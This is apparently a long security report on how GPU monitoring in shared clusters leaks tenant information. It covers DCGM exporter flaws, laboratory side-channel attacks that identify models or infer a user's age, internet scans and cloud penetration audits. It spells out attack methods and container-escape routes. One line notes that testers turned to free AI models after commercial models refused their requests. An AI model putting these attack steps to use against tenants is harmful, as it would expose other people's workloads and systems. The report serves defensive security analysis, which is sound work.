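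- how many GPUs the node has, their models and the driver version
- which namespace, pod and container holds each GPU, and which GPUs are free
- when a pod gets a GPU and when it gives it up, to within about a minute
- how much GPU memory is in use, how busy the GPU is and how much power it draws
- how much data the GPU exchanges with the rest of the machine and, over NVLink, with other GPUs
- the code and description of the GPU's latest error, which may come from failing hardware or from a bug in the tenant's program

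With optional settings, the page can also include the board's serial number, its firmware version and the pod labels that a tenant uses internally.

The names may be the most revealing part. Engineers tend to name pods after what they do, and platforms often name namespaces after customers. The example line above shows that a customer called Acme is fine-tuning a model for a support bot. Laboratory researchers have tried to identify models from their power use, but here the exporter copies identifying names directly from the pod's description.

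One look at the metrics page shows only current values. The Prometheus database stores their history, often for weeks and for every node, so access to it is much more useful. It could show how many GPUs a competitor uses, when a large training run began and whether the run keeps crashing.

The Helm chart creates a service that is reachable only from inside the cluster, with encryption off and no user accounts. Any pod in the cluster can therefore read the metrics unless a network rule blocks it.

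### Flaws in DCGM's host engine

The host engine often runs as root, and its clients can read metrics, start diagnostic tests and change some GPU settings, such as power limits. A flaw in it can therefore give an attacker much more than access to metrics.

The most serious disclosed flaw, CVE-2021-34398, was in DCGM's diagnostic module. According to MITRE's *CVE-2021-34398* (2021), any user could make the DCGM server, which usually runs as root, load shared libraries of the user's choice. An attacker with a low-privileged account on the machine could therefore run code with the server's privileges. The flaw scored 7.8 and affected every version before 2.2.9. In NVIDIAScape, four years later, a privileged program in another component also loaded an attacker's library.

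The danger was greatest on servers where several people log in directly, as on many university clusters. A tenant confined to a Kubernetes pod would first need a way to reach the DCGM server. If that server ran in its own container, the attacker would at first control only that container and whatever host access it had.

*CVE-2022-21820* (2022), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the host engine that an attacker could exploit over the network without an account on the machine. The host engine detected certain errors but did not act on them, which could lead to limited code execution, higher privileges, some disruption and limited effects on data.

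This flaw mattered most where administrators ran DCGM separately and had the exporter connect to it over the network. Kubernetes lets pods connect to each other unless someone restricts them, so a tenant's pod might have been able to reach the host engine as easily as the exporter could. By default, the host engine runs inside the exporter's process and doesn't normally need its own network port, so that setup was much less exposed to attack.

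CVE-2023-0208 let a user with local access overflow a block of memory by sending data through the host engine's socket, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-0208* (2023). The attacker could crash the service or tamper with data, but the record doesn't list data theft as an effect. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in DCGM 3.1.7 and released an exporter with that version on 31 March 2023, a day before the record appeared.

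OSV scores this flaw at 7.1, while Vulners' *CVE-2023-0208* lists it at 8.4. The ratings differ only in whether the damage can spread beyond DCGM. On a shared node, the higher score seems more realistic if DCGM runs as root on the host, because corrupted memory in a root process can sometimes give an attacker control of the machine. Neither rating is based on an attacker gaining that control.

AMD's metrics exporter, which administrators install to read GPU data, had a comparable flaw, CVE-2026-0481. It accepted connections on any of the machine's network addresses, and AMD found that a remote attacker without an account could change the GPU's configuration. The flaw affected only the Debian package, not the Docker or Kubernetes versions.

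### The exporter's profiling endpoints

The newest flaw, CVE-2026-47483, is in the exporter itself. NVIDIA wrote the exporter in Go, which includes a profiling tool called pprof that shows where a program spends its time and memory. The exporter made pprof available at `/debug/pprof` on its web server to anyone who could connect, without a password.

Each profiling request makes the exporter do extra work, and an attacker can send many at once. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.2 and lists denial of service and information disclosure as the possible effects. The attacker needs network access to the exporter but not an account or a GPU. On a cluster without network restrictions, an attacker could send the requests from any tenant's pod.

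CERT.UG's *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, from Uganda's national computer emergency team, rates the flaw as medium. It warns that an attack can use up processor time, memory and file descriptors (the handles a program needs for open files and connections), and that a long attack could destabilise the whole host. NVIDIA's Helm chart makes that less likely because it limits the exporter to a fifth of a processor core and 512 MiB of memory, so the exporter would probably fail long before the node did. NVIDIA's quickstart command for Docker sets no such limits.

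An attacker who wants to hide something, such as a cryptocurrency miner on stolen GPU time, still benefits from disabling the exporter. The attacker can remove it by changing a node label, which requires permission to edit the node, or crash it by flooding the profiling endpoints, which requires only a network connection. Kubernetes restarts a crashed exporter, but the attacker can repeat the requests. Each restart also resets any error totals that an administrator has set the exporter to keep in memory.

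The information disclosure is probably modest. Go's profiler can return the program's start command, a summary of its memory use and traces of the functions it is running. The start command might include the address of a separate host engine, which would help someone looking for a way into DCGM. There is no sign in the record that an attacker could run code or read a tenant's model.

No exploitation was known when the record appeared on 28 July 2026, but CISA assessed that the attack could be automated.

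### Whether version 4.8.2 is affected

The sources differ on which exporter version fixed this flaw. According to NVIDIA's release notes, version 4.8.2, released on 7 May 2026, made the profiling endpoints opt-in. But NixOS's *NIXPKGS-2026-2306* (2026), an entry in a Linux distribution's security tracker, lists versions up to 4.8.2 as affected. AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists 4.8.2 as both an affected version and a patch.

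Part of the confusion comes from NVIDIA's release numbering. Until 4.8.4, each release number had a DCGM version followed by an exporter version, as in 4.5.3-4.8.2. The tracker lists DCGM 4.5.2 and exporter 4.8.2 as the last affected versions, but NVIDIA released DCGM 4.5.2 with exporter 4.8.1. If the DCGM number is correct, the last vulnerable release was 4.5.2-4.8.1, and exporter 4.8.2 should not be listed as affected.

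Another explanation is that 4.8.2 remained vulnerable when an administrator turned profiling on. Version 4.8.3, from 15 July, strengthened the checks on that option, according to the release notes. The exporter now requires a web configuration file, which can set up encryption or passwords, before it enables profiling. This explanation would fit both the release notes and the affected range, but the version lists alone can't confirm it.

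Under either explanation, version 4.8.2 does not expose the profiling endpoints by default. Administrators who use profiling should run 4.8.3 or later. Version 4.8.4 also limits simultaneous requests for the metrics page, which an attacker could otherwise try to overload in a similar way.

Older versions of the exporter are still being distributed. The NixOS tracker shows version 4.4.0, from August 2025, in both the distribution's 26.05 release and its development branch. Datadog's instructions use a 2023 image that is also in the affected range, and they give the exporter nearly full control of the host.

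## Laboratory experiments on inferring workloads from GPU telemetry

GPU metrics can reveal what a tenant is running even when the exporter leaves out pod names, because power draw, temperature and data traffic depend on the program. Researchers call this a side channel, because information leaks through a by-product of the computation instead of its output. In laboratory tests, they have used GPU side channels to recognise language models, to tell training from inference (running a model that is already trained) and, in one case, to estimate the age of a chatbot's user.

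Some attackers in these experiments read telemetry, the measurements that NVIDIA's software supplies, usually through NVML. Others time their own programs, which run more slowly when a neighbour is using the same hardware or driver. This competition is called contention, and an administrator can't stop it by hiding metrics.

NVML and the exporter also suit different attackers. Inside an ordinary container, NVML normally covers only the GPUs assigned to that container, so a tenant can use it to learn about a victim only if the two share a physical GPU. However, NVML can return many readings a second. The exporter covers every GPU on the node, whoever is using it, but by default its values change only every 30 seconds.

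### Recognising models by power and temperature

*Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a GPU's power and temperature are enough to identify a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Any user can read both through NVML without root access. In its scenario, the attacker and the victim rent separate virtual machines that share one physical GPU, and the attacker reads the sensors with `nvidia-smi` or a Python library.

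The first experiment used a small translation model on a laptop GPU. Power rose to about 6 watts while the model's encoder processed the sentence, and to about 20 watts while its decoder generated the translation. The decoder's input grows with every word it produces, so the power climbed in steps. Models with more layers drew more power and produced more steps. An image-recognition network with an older design drew a steady 27.5 watts.

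The main experiments used an A40, a data-centre GPU. The researchers ran each model continuously and recorded power and temperature for 120 seconds, at 7 readings a second. They collected 100 of these traces per model, trained a classifier on 80% of them and tested it on the rest:

- With nine transformers that the researchers had built, the classifier always got the number of attention heads right (parallel units within each layer that relate words to each other). It got the number of layers right at least 96% of the time.
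- With eight published language models from four families, it named the family correctly 89% of the time on average. It then picked the right model every time in the two families that the researchers examined further.
- With eight vision models, it named the family correctly 85% of the time on average.

Four of the eight language models belong to one family, T5, so a classifier that always answered "T5" would have been right half the time. An accuracy of 89% is a large improvement on that, but the classifier only had to choose among models it had already seen on the same GPU. To get its perfect scores within families, it had to tell apart only two or four known models, which is easier than working out the structure of an unfamiliar one. The researchers point out that the most downloaded models share a small set of designs. A model that a company had designed itself would probably be harder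 to classify.

The test conditions also helped the attacker, because every trace began with the GPU at 28 °C and the researchers let it cool between runs. They argue that an attacker would not need a cool start against a service that runs continuously. Other programs on the GPU made little difference. Average accuracy for model families was still about 89% with a matrix multiplication running alongside, and it fell only slightly with three or four processes.

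Chaudhuri and colleagues used the details they had recovered from the leak to build substitutes for two vision models. They then altered images to fool the substitutes, and on average 93% of these attacks also fooled the original models.

These tests almost certainly ran without MIG isolation between attacker and victim, so the results apply to a GPU that several processes share without hardware partitions. The researchers assume that the attacker and the victim hold separate MIG instances, and they describe their tests with background programs as MIG-enabled. But NVIDIA does not support MIG on the A40 they used, and they give no instance sizes or virtual machine layout for it.

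### Reading a whole GPU's power from one partition

Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026) confirmed in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* that an attacker in one MIG instance can read the power draw of the entire GPU, as Chaudhuri and colleagues had assumed. They used an A100, which supports MIG, and gave a container one small instance with 10 GB of memory. A process in the container could read the GPU's total power draw through NVML without root access.

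The researchers did not run any attacks from inside that container. They ran their main GPU experiment, which infers a person's age, from an ordinary user account on the host, outside any MIG instance. Kubernetes tenants don't normally have such an account.

The victim was a language model that keeps a summary of the earlier conversation as a fixed-size block of numbers. It is also a "mixture of experts", which means that each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token (a word or part of a word). The attack works like this:

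1. The service processes eight harmless tokens in a batch of 16 conversations, made up of the victim's conversation and 15 copies of a public one.
2. The victim's history affects which experts the model uses. If they differ from the experts that the public conversation needs, the GPU has extra work to do and the batch takes longer.
3. The attacker reads the GPU's power every 20 milliseconds and looks for the drop that marks the end of the work.
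4. The attacker compares this time with the time for a batch that contains only the public conversation.
5. After repeating the comparison with four different public conversations, the attacker feeds the results into a predictor that has learned from other people of known age.

The attack uses power readings only for timing, so the wattage itself doesn't matter. The conversation histories came from SynthPAI, a published collection of comments by 300 invented authors.

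In the first run, the researchers controlled the batches and monitored power from a separate account. For 60 authors the predictor had not seen, its age estimates were off by 7.78 years on average. Always guessing the median age gave an error of 11.33 years. When the researchers read the model's choice of experts directly from the software, the error was 7.56 years, so using power measurements instead lost very little accuracy.

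In the second run, the same account sent the requests and read the power, which is closer to a real attack. The error rose to 9.64 years, less than two years better than guessing. The researchers calculated that an improvement of that size would arise by chance about one time in 40. The second run reused the same 60 authors, so it is weak evidence of how well the attack works on other people.

The attacker also needs unusual access to the service. In the second run, the service gave the attacker's account a handle for each victim's session, which let it add text to the conversation but not read the history or the model's response. A real service would have little reason to let one user continue another's session. The first run also required 320 seconds of measurement for each author, in addition to calibration with 24 other authors. For that run, the researchers removed the neighbouring MIG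 instance and kept other jobs out of the victim's instance. Busy neighbours would probably have hidden the drop in power that the attacker looks for.

The access test is more worrying for a shared cluster because it needed only a container with a MIG instance. But neither study carried out the full attack, which would mean recognising a victim's model from another MIG instance's power reading.

### NVIDIA's reply

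Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA before publishing them. NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be off in more security-sensitive settings, such as MIG and confidential computing. It said it was cautiously evaluating how much more telemetry it could safely expose, and offered to credit the researchers on its product security page.

This advice conflicts with the defaults of NVIDIA's software. If an administrator installs the GPU Operator on a MIG node and keeps the default settings, it publishes the telemetry that NVIDIA says should be off. NVIDIA's reply is also unclear about whether it meant tenants' access to NVML, the exporter's metrics or both.

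In the A100 test, the tenant had access to NVML by default. The host ran driver 560.35.03, which is older than the Operator's current default, so newer drivers may behave differently.

Linux developers took a stricter approach to a similar problem with processors. After researchers recovered encryption keys from power readings that any user could access, Linux restricted those readings, according to Fu and colleagues.

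### Traffic over PCIe and NVLink

MIG instances also share the GPU's PCIe connection to the rest of the machine. In *Veiled Pathways* (2024), Miao, Zhang and colleagues found that instances compete for bandwidth on this connection and that an attacker can exploit this without root access. According to Fu and colleagues' summary of the attack, a tenant in one MIG instance reads the PCIe traffic through NVML and identifies the language model that a victim is running in another. Unlike in the power experiments, the attacker and the victim were in separate instances. Miao, Zhang and colleagues told NVIDIA in February 2024, and NVIDIA acknowledged receiving their report.

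Miao and colleagues also examined GPUs that programs share through MPS, which doesn't partition the hardware. The programs share the GPU's memory clock, which on a desktop RTX 3080 ran at 405 MHz when the GPU was idle and at 9,251 MHz once any program started, even an empty one. Two cooperating programs can use this clock as a covert channel. The sender keeps the clock fast for a chosen length of time, and the receiver reads its speed through NVML.

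A covert channel of this kind might also work through the exporter, because the sender can slow down to match the receiver. A program that kept a GPU busy or idle for a minute at a time could send about 60 bits an hour, enough for a short password, to anyone who can read the metrics page. The researchers did not test this.

NVLink leaks information in a similar way. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) read its traffic counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's profiling interface. Some counters add up the traffic of every program on a link, including other users'. The researchers also timed their own transfers, which slowed when the victim was using the link. They tested two systems with older GPUs, a DGX-1 server with P100s and a Google cloud machine with V100s.

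The spy program tried to identify which of 18 applications the victim was running. The table gives the best F1 scores, which combine how often its identifications were correct with the share of each application's cases it identified.

| System | Timing only | Timing and counters |
|---|---|---|
| DGX-1, 2 GPUs | 82.7% | 92.2% |
| DGX-1, 8 GPUs | 82.3% | 90.9% |
| Google cloud, 2 GPUs | 96.8% | 97.8% |
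| Google cloud, 8 GPUs | 73.4% | 85.4% |

The counters helped in every case, but the spy did well without them. In another test, it had to recognise which of 50 cartoon characters the victim was drawing with Blender, a 3D graphics program, where guessing would be right 2% of the time. The spy scored over 40% when the counters were limited to one reading a second, and over 83% when it had no counters and estimated the traffic from its own timings.

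Since 2019, NVIDIA's driver has had an option that keeps ordinary users from reading the counters. An attacker in a virtual machine may be able to avoid this by installing an older driver, but a tenant in an ordinary container can't replace the driver. Zhang and colleagues read a victim's traffic from a second virtual machine and recognised the characters with an F1 score of 88.6%. They had created both virtual machines inside one rented Google machine, so the attack did not cross the boundary between two Google customers.

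### Telling training from other work

Identifying the type of work is easier than identifying the model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) wanted to help regulators and cloud providers detect model training. They recorded nine NVML readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and PCIe traffic, during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop card to the B200. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, video work and cryptocurrency mining.

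The classifier was 98.2% accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training a model, and it wrongly flagged about 3% of other work as training. With only five seconds of data, its accuracy was 98.15%. A classifier trained on one data-centre GPU model was over 90% accurate on others, so an attacker could train the classifier on a different GPU from the victim's. Classifiers trained on consumer cards were often less than 50% accurate on data-centre GPUs.

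A provider might infer workloads from GPU telemetry to check what its customers are doing, but a neighbour or competitor with the same readings could infer them too.

Researchers have also worked with data from clusters in everyday use. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) provided monitoring data from 3,430 labelled deep-learning jobs on a university system for others to classify. Each sample covers about a minute and has 540 readings from each of seven GPU sensors. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025), a study of the Perlmutter supercomputer, cites earlier research that used monitoring data to find jobs running the same application.

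A probe outside the GPU can record much finer detail than NVML. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped one around the power cables of an H200 and took 10 million readings a second. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Most of the useful signal was below about 20 kHz, whereas NVML updates only tens of times a second. The probe needs physical access to the server, so an ordinary tenant could not use it.

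Both classifiers work best when the person running the program isn't trying to hide it. Gargiulo and Kulp found that deliberately altering a training program can make detection less reliable, but this also slows training.

### What an attacker can learn from exported metrics

The exporter provides far fewer readings than these researchers used. In their first run, Fu and colleagues took a reading every 20 milliseconds for 36 seconds, 1,800 in total. A Prometheus server that fetches the metrics every 15 seconds would get two or three readings in that time, and with the exporter's default settings, only one or two of those would be new values.

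| Experiment | Recording | Readings in the experiment | Fetches every 15 seconds | New values at the exporter's default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | 36 seconds | 1,800 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | 120 seconds | 840 | 8 | 4 |
| *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* | 60 seconds | 540 | 4 | 2 |
| Rahman and Tajdari, longer recording | 30 seconds | 30 | 2 | 1 |
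| Rahman and Tajdari, shorter recording | 5 seconds | 5 | 0 or 1 | 0 or 1 |

The age attack would not work as designed with readings 30 seconds apart, because they can't show when a batch ended. In the researchers' validation test, batches with a private conversation took only about a second longer on average than those without one. The exporter's running total of energy might reveal some of the difference, but the researchers did not use that total, and other tenants' work on the GPU would also add to it.

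A few power and temperature readings might distinguish a small model from a large one if each ran continuously, because temperature changes slowly and the models on the A40 differed in how much power they drew over the full two minutes. The readings are much less likely to distinguish models of similar size, and Chaudhuri and colleagues did not test their classifier at such a slow sampling rate.

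Training detection is the result most likely to carry over to data from the exporter. The classifier needed only five readings, which would take about two and a half minutes to collect from the exporter, and many training runs last for hours or days. The exporter's default metrics cover much the same quantities as the classifier's nine inputs. An attacker could not see the timing of individual training steps, which the classifier uses, but would still have average power and utilization. Measuring the classifier's accuracy on such data would require retraining it.

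Some clusters collect far more than the defaults. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded NVML and DCGM data every second for 31 days on 756 GPUs at a university. Collection used less than 0.05% of a node's processor time, so other operators have little reason to avoid it. An attacker who stole such records would have readings as frequent as those Rahman and Tajdari used, without running anything on a GPU node. The attacker might not need a classifier, because the records included job names, and Lei and colleagues sorted the jobs into training, inference and other work by searching the job details for keywords.

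*Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026), a monitoring study of a cluster with A100 GPUs, reports that DCGM can take at most 10 readings a second. That would give 360 readings in 36 seconds, faster than the 7 a second that Chaudhuri and colleagues used. A cluster that had copied Datadog's very short refresh interval might publish close to 10 power readings a second. An outsider would have to fetch the exporter's page just as often to benefit, since Prometheus stores only the values it fetches.

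With default settings, exported metrics show when a tenant is working and probably whether it is training a model. To recognise a particular model reliably, an attacker needs faster sampling on the node, through NVML for power and PCIe traffic or through CUPTI for the NVLink counters. The age attack needs both NVML and access to the victim's session.

### Attacks that read no telemetry

Contention attacks would still work if an administrator removed the exporter and blocked tenants from using NVML. In *PAGE404*, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) demonstrated one on the GH200, a module that combines a CPU and a GPU. The attack goes through NVIDIA's kernel driver.

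When a program on the GH200's GPU often uses data in the CPU's memory, the driver moves that data into the GPU's memory. The driver handles these moves for every tenant, even those in separate MIG instances. The attacker triggers moves of its own data and measures how long each one takes. If the victim's program is also making requests to the driver, for example as it loads a model, the attacker's moves take longer. The pattern of delays differs between models.

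The researchers recorded 100 traces for each of 20 language models, with about 120,000 measurements in 48 seconds. Their best classifier identified the model 94% of the time. When they trained a classifier on one cloud provider's machine and tested it on another's, accuracy fell to 72%, compared with the 5% expected from guessing. They also estimated how much text a small model had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but they tested this with only 20 prompts. The attack also recognised programs that used only the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy.

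NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and untrusted tenants don't share NVLink. The researchers answer that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. They are right about this, since the delays arise in the driver. The leak is coarse in that it exposes no prompts or model weights. But power and temperature readings reveal much the same information, and for those NVIDIA advised disabling telemetry.

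Fu and colleagues mention two more contention channels from 2026. The GPU's cache can be used to identify models across MIG partitions, and the processor's cache can be used to identify AI workloads with over 99% accuracy.

Giving each tenant a separate GPU doesn't remove contention either. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, put the attacker and victim on different GPUs in the same server. Both GPUs accessed the server's main memory through the same memory controller. The attacker repeatedly timed reads of its own data in main memory, and the reads slowed when the victim's GPU was writing to many different parts of that memory.

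The length of the slowdown shows how long the victim's model spends on an answer. The researchers, who tested five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, used it to rank answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. Some models give much shorter answers when they refuse a request, and with those the attacker could also infer refusals. The best balanced accuracy was 95.5% (guessing scores 50%). A refusal suggests that the user asked for something the model treats as forbidden, so the attacker learns something about a private prompt.

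This attack works only when the victim's GPU writes steadily to main memory, as it does when a model keeps some of its data there. Even then, it failed on about a third of new victim processes. It found no usable signal when vLLM with LMCache, which companies use to serve models to customers, wrote to memory in short bursts. The position of the GPUs in the server also matters. A victim on the same memory controller as the attacker slowed the attacker's reads by hundreds of nanoseconds, while a victim on a different controller changed them by less than one nanosecond.

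## Internet scans, cluster audits and a reported breach

An attacker can read metrics from an internet-exposed exporter without using any of the laboratory techniques. In spring 2026, researchers at the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers with a DCGM exporter that anyone could reach. All sent metrics over unencrypted HTTP, and none required a password (Markovic, 2026, *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*).

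### DCGM exporters on the public internet

Lava scanned the internet four times between March and May. The servers reported more than 12,000 different GPUs, which Lava valued at about $100 million. The exporter publishes a permanent identifier for each GPU, so the researchers could recognise one they had already seen, even if its server had changed address.

The GPUs included B300s, H200s and H100s, which companies buy for large AI workloads, as well as RTX 5090 and 4090 gaming cards. Lava's valuation works out to about $8,000 per GPU, far less than a new H100 costs, so cheaper cards probably made up much of the total. About 44% of the GPUs were in the United States, 2,054 were in Romania and 1,967 were in China.

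Nearly 300 organisations owned the exporters. Some of the exporters ran on machines that customers had rented from GPU cloud providers, including Voltage Park, Lambda, Northern Data and DigitalOcean. The largest group was at Voltage Park, with 71 DCGM exporters and 672 copies of Node Exporter, a similar program that monitors a machine's processor, memory and disks. Voltage Park confirmed that its customers had installed all the DCGM exporters and most of the Node Exporters, and its security team contacted those customers.

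Voltage Park's answer covers less than 4% of the servers Lava found. On the rest, the exposure depends partly on who installed the exporter. A customer who leaves it open on a server they rent whole mainly exposes their own work, while a provider who leaves it open on a shared node exposes every tenant there. The published totals don't separate these cases.

The scans also don't show how many of the exporters came from the GPU Operator. NVIDIA's Kubernetes packages normally make the exporter reachable only from inside the cluster, so an administrator has to change something to open it to the internet. Accidental exposure is easier with Docker, because starting the exporter with a published port opens it to the internet if the server has a public address and no firewall.

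About a quarter of the servers also offered the profiling endpoints that an attacker can flood to crash the exporter (CVE-2026-47483). Markovic writes that Lava's team at first blamed the servers' administrators, then found the same endpoints exposed in NVIDIA's unmodified official container. The other servers may have run versions without the endpoints, or a proxy may have passed on only the metrics page. NVIDIA made the endpoints opt-in on 7 May, near the end of Lava's scans, so the figure doesn't measure how many servers are still vulnerable.

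### Other scans, and what a count can show

GPU exporters are a small part of the monitoring software exposed on the public internet. Aqua Nautilus, a research team at the cloud security company Aqua, had earlier found more than 40,000 exposed Prometheus servers and 296,000 exposed exporters of all kinds. Some were leaking passwords, access tokens and internal addresses, according to HackSignal's *Critical Security Flaws Found in 336,000 Exposed Prometheus Monitoring Servers*. The title counts all 336,000 as servers, although nearly nine in ten were exporters.

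The distinction matters because only the Prometheus servers store past readings from many machines. Container metrics are also exposed to the internet. Trend Micro's *Observability Exposed* examined public endpoints of cAdvisor, a Google tool that reports the resources each container on a machine uses.

These counts can also go out of date quickly. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that exposed AI infrastructure grew by 63% in nine months (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet’s attack surface moves at very different speeds*). Exposure of industrial control systems rose by only 4%. The AI category includes much more than GPU monitoring, so the number of open DCGM exporters may have grown at a different rate.

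Lava also looked for baseboard management controllers, small computers that let administrators restart or reinstall a server even when its operating system is not running. On 6 May, it found 36,872 public endpoints for IPMI, a protocol used to control them. About two thirds returned data that an attacker could use to guess a password offline. An attacker who gained control of a GPU node's controller could take over the node without touching the driver, the toolkit or any other GPU software.

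BTW Media argues that such counts are easy to misread. An address can change hands or be shared by several machines, and a response from a server does not mean that anyone has broken into it. For DCGM exporters, the GPU identifiers solve only the counting problem. Lava's scans show that strangers could read the metrics, but not whether anyone hostile did.

An internet scan also misses exporters that other tenants can reach but outsiders can't. These exporters matter most on a shared cluster, and finding them requires an account inside it.

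### How SemiAnalysis tested GPU clouds

The research company SemiAnalysis had that kind of access. It rates "neoclouds", companies whose main business is renting out GPUs, and between April and July 2026 it tested 32 clusters from 25 providers. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports the results.

The testers worked with a customer's level of access. Their software compared the driver, container software and firmware versions on a cluster with the oldest versions that had no known flaws. They also tried some attacks and interviewed providers and their customers. They looked only for publicly known flaws and configuration mistakes, and some of the flaws had been public for more than three years.

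The sample is not representative. Providers had given SemiAnalysis the clusters, so they knew a reviewer would be using them, and some may have prepared them with special care. Others may have taken less care than usual. One provider blamed a missing security key on the rush to hand over the cluster and said it had not finished the setup.

Nanos and colleagues don't report how many of the 32 clusters had each fault. Their results are good evidence that these faults occur at companies with paying customers, but don't show how common they are. SemiAnalysis also sells industry research and promotes its own auditing software in the article. In its favour, it says that every provider either confirmed a fix in writing or let the testers verify one.

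Many of the faults did not involve GPU agents. On two clusters, the testers could list machines outside their own cluster because of mistakes in the security keys for InfiniBand, a fast network that links GPU servers. One list had 532 entries, including other customers' hostnames. Other providers had left server management controllers open or not restricted access to storage.

### An outdated GPU Operator at a provider with several other faults

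The most serious case was at a provider that used vCluster, open-source software that gives each tenant what looks like a separate Kubernetes cluster. vCluster's documentation recommends private nodes for each tenant, but this provider's tenants shared nodes. The testers could see the names of other tenants' namespaces, the labels on nodes and the resources of the physical machines.

They then found that the cluster's software, including the GPU Operator that all tenants shared, was more than two years out of date. The provider had not properly set up a rule to block network traffic between tenants by default. The kubelet on every node was reachable at a public internet address.

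Together, these faults gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials and run code in that tenant's environment. They built one of the attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second tenant account, which the provider had set up for them.

The article doesn't identify the GPU Operator as a step in the demonstrated attack. The provider fixed the problem mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations, which suggests that shared nodes and weak separation between tenants mattered more than the Operator. Updating the Operator would not have removed the kubelets' public addresses or blocked traffic between pods.

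The old GPU Operator alone would probably have let a tenant with a malicious image escape to the host, unless the provider had separately installed a newer toolkit. Any release that was two years old by mid-2026 came out before version 24.6.2, the first to include the fix for CVE-2024-0132. The testers had easier options and didn't report trying this escape.

One of the other tenants was a company that sells access to AI models through OpenRouter, a marketplace for such services. An attacker on the cluster might have read its users' prompts or changed the models' responses. Some programming assistants run commands from a model's response without asking the user, so a changed response could run an attacker's command on the computer of someone who had no dealings with the GPU provider.

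### A Prometheus key that could read every tenant

At another provider, the testers received a login for Grafana, a program that displays monitoring data as graphs. Their cluster had four nodes, but the dashboard also showed another tenant's machine. The provider fixed this after the testers reported it.

The testers then found that the Grafana dashboard was fetching its data from Prometheus with a key that could read every tenant's logs and metrics. Only the dashboard kept tenants from seeing each other's data, and the testers could bypass it by sending requests directly to Prometheus. The tenants included banks, telecommunications companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency.

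The data included:

- live GPU utilization and NVLink traffic
- pod names, and the number of pods in each namespace
- project names from Slurm, a program that schedules batch jobs
- request counts and response times from vLLM, which serves language models
- how full each directory or storage volume was
- the customers of tenants who were reselling GPUs

The GPU readings probably came from GPU agents, since the DCGM exporter publishes both kinds. The fault was in the key, so updating the exporter would not have helped. Removing the exporter would have hidden the GPU readings but left the names, project details and request counts exposed.

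An attacker with this key could have read the pod and project names directly, without the inference that the laboratory attacks rely on. They would also have seen every tenant at once, without sharing a GPU or node with any of them.

### NVIDIAScape on rented machines

In the third case, the GPU software was directly at fault. The testers built a container image that exploits NVIDIAScape (CVE-2025-23266), the toolkit flaw in which a privileged hook loads a library from the tenant's image. The library leaves a marker and records which program loaded it and under which user account. When the container starts, a second program looks for that record as proof that the image's code ran on the host with the hook's privileges.

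The attack worked at several providers, on machines still running a toolkit version older than 1.17.8. NVIDIA had released that version in July 2025, at least nine months before the testing began. Nanos and colleagues don't say how many providers they tried or how many had updated, so their result can't be used to check Wiz's estimate that 37% of cloud environments could be vulnerable.

In these tests, the "host" was a virtual machine. The testers became root on it and did not try to break out of it. The article doesn't report whether several customers' containers shared the virtual machine, so it's unclear how much a container escape would have exposed.

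Large providers had outdated components too. Microsoft's Azure ran an NVIDIA driver below the minimum safe version on both the Kubernetes and Slurm clusters that SemiAnalysis tested, although the toolkit and runc on the Kubernetes cluster passed their checks. This fits the evidence that drivers are harder to update than other GPU software. It doesn't prove that a tenant could have attacked Azure, because the check only reads a version number.

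In one comparison, a provider with a much lower rating failed all four checks, which covered CUDA, runc, Docker and network card firmware. Its version of Docker had a flaw that let a malicious container run code as root on the host, so a tenant might have escaped the container without using NVIDIA's software.

Only a few of the providers had an automated system for following security bulletins. Most of the others updated on a fixed schedule, monthly or less often. Attackers may need much less time than that. The testers wrote most of their demonstration attacks by hand or with help from freely available AI models, after the leading commercial models refused many of their requests.

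### The persistence daemon's socket on OpenShift

In the penetration test that a customer reported to Red Hat, testers examined an OpenShift cluster's GPU nodes from inside an ordinary container. They searched the container's list of mounted files and found the socket of the host service `nvidia-persistenced`. They reported the same socket in every container that used a GPU and rated the finding high severity.

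The socket's permissions let any user connect to it, so a program in the container would not need to be root. Since the customer had not mounted it, the toolkit most likely mounted it. If so, the socket was there by design, and other clusters probably have it too.

The testers did not show an attack through the socket, so the report is evidence of an extra connection between tenants' containers and a host service, but not of a way to escape the containers. Red Hat's tracker lists the issue as unresolved and unassigned.

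The same test confirms on a working system that the container had the device file of only one numbered GPU, `/dev/nvidia2`, so it could not open the node's other GPUs directly. It also confirms that the container had the kernel driver's control and Unified Virtual Memory device files, with permissions that let any user read and write them.

The testers could also read the exact driver version from inside the container, so a tenant can learn it without access to the exporter.

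### The NHN Cloud breach

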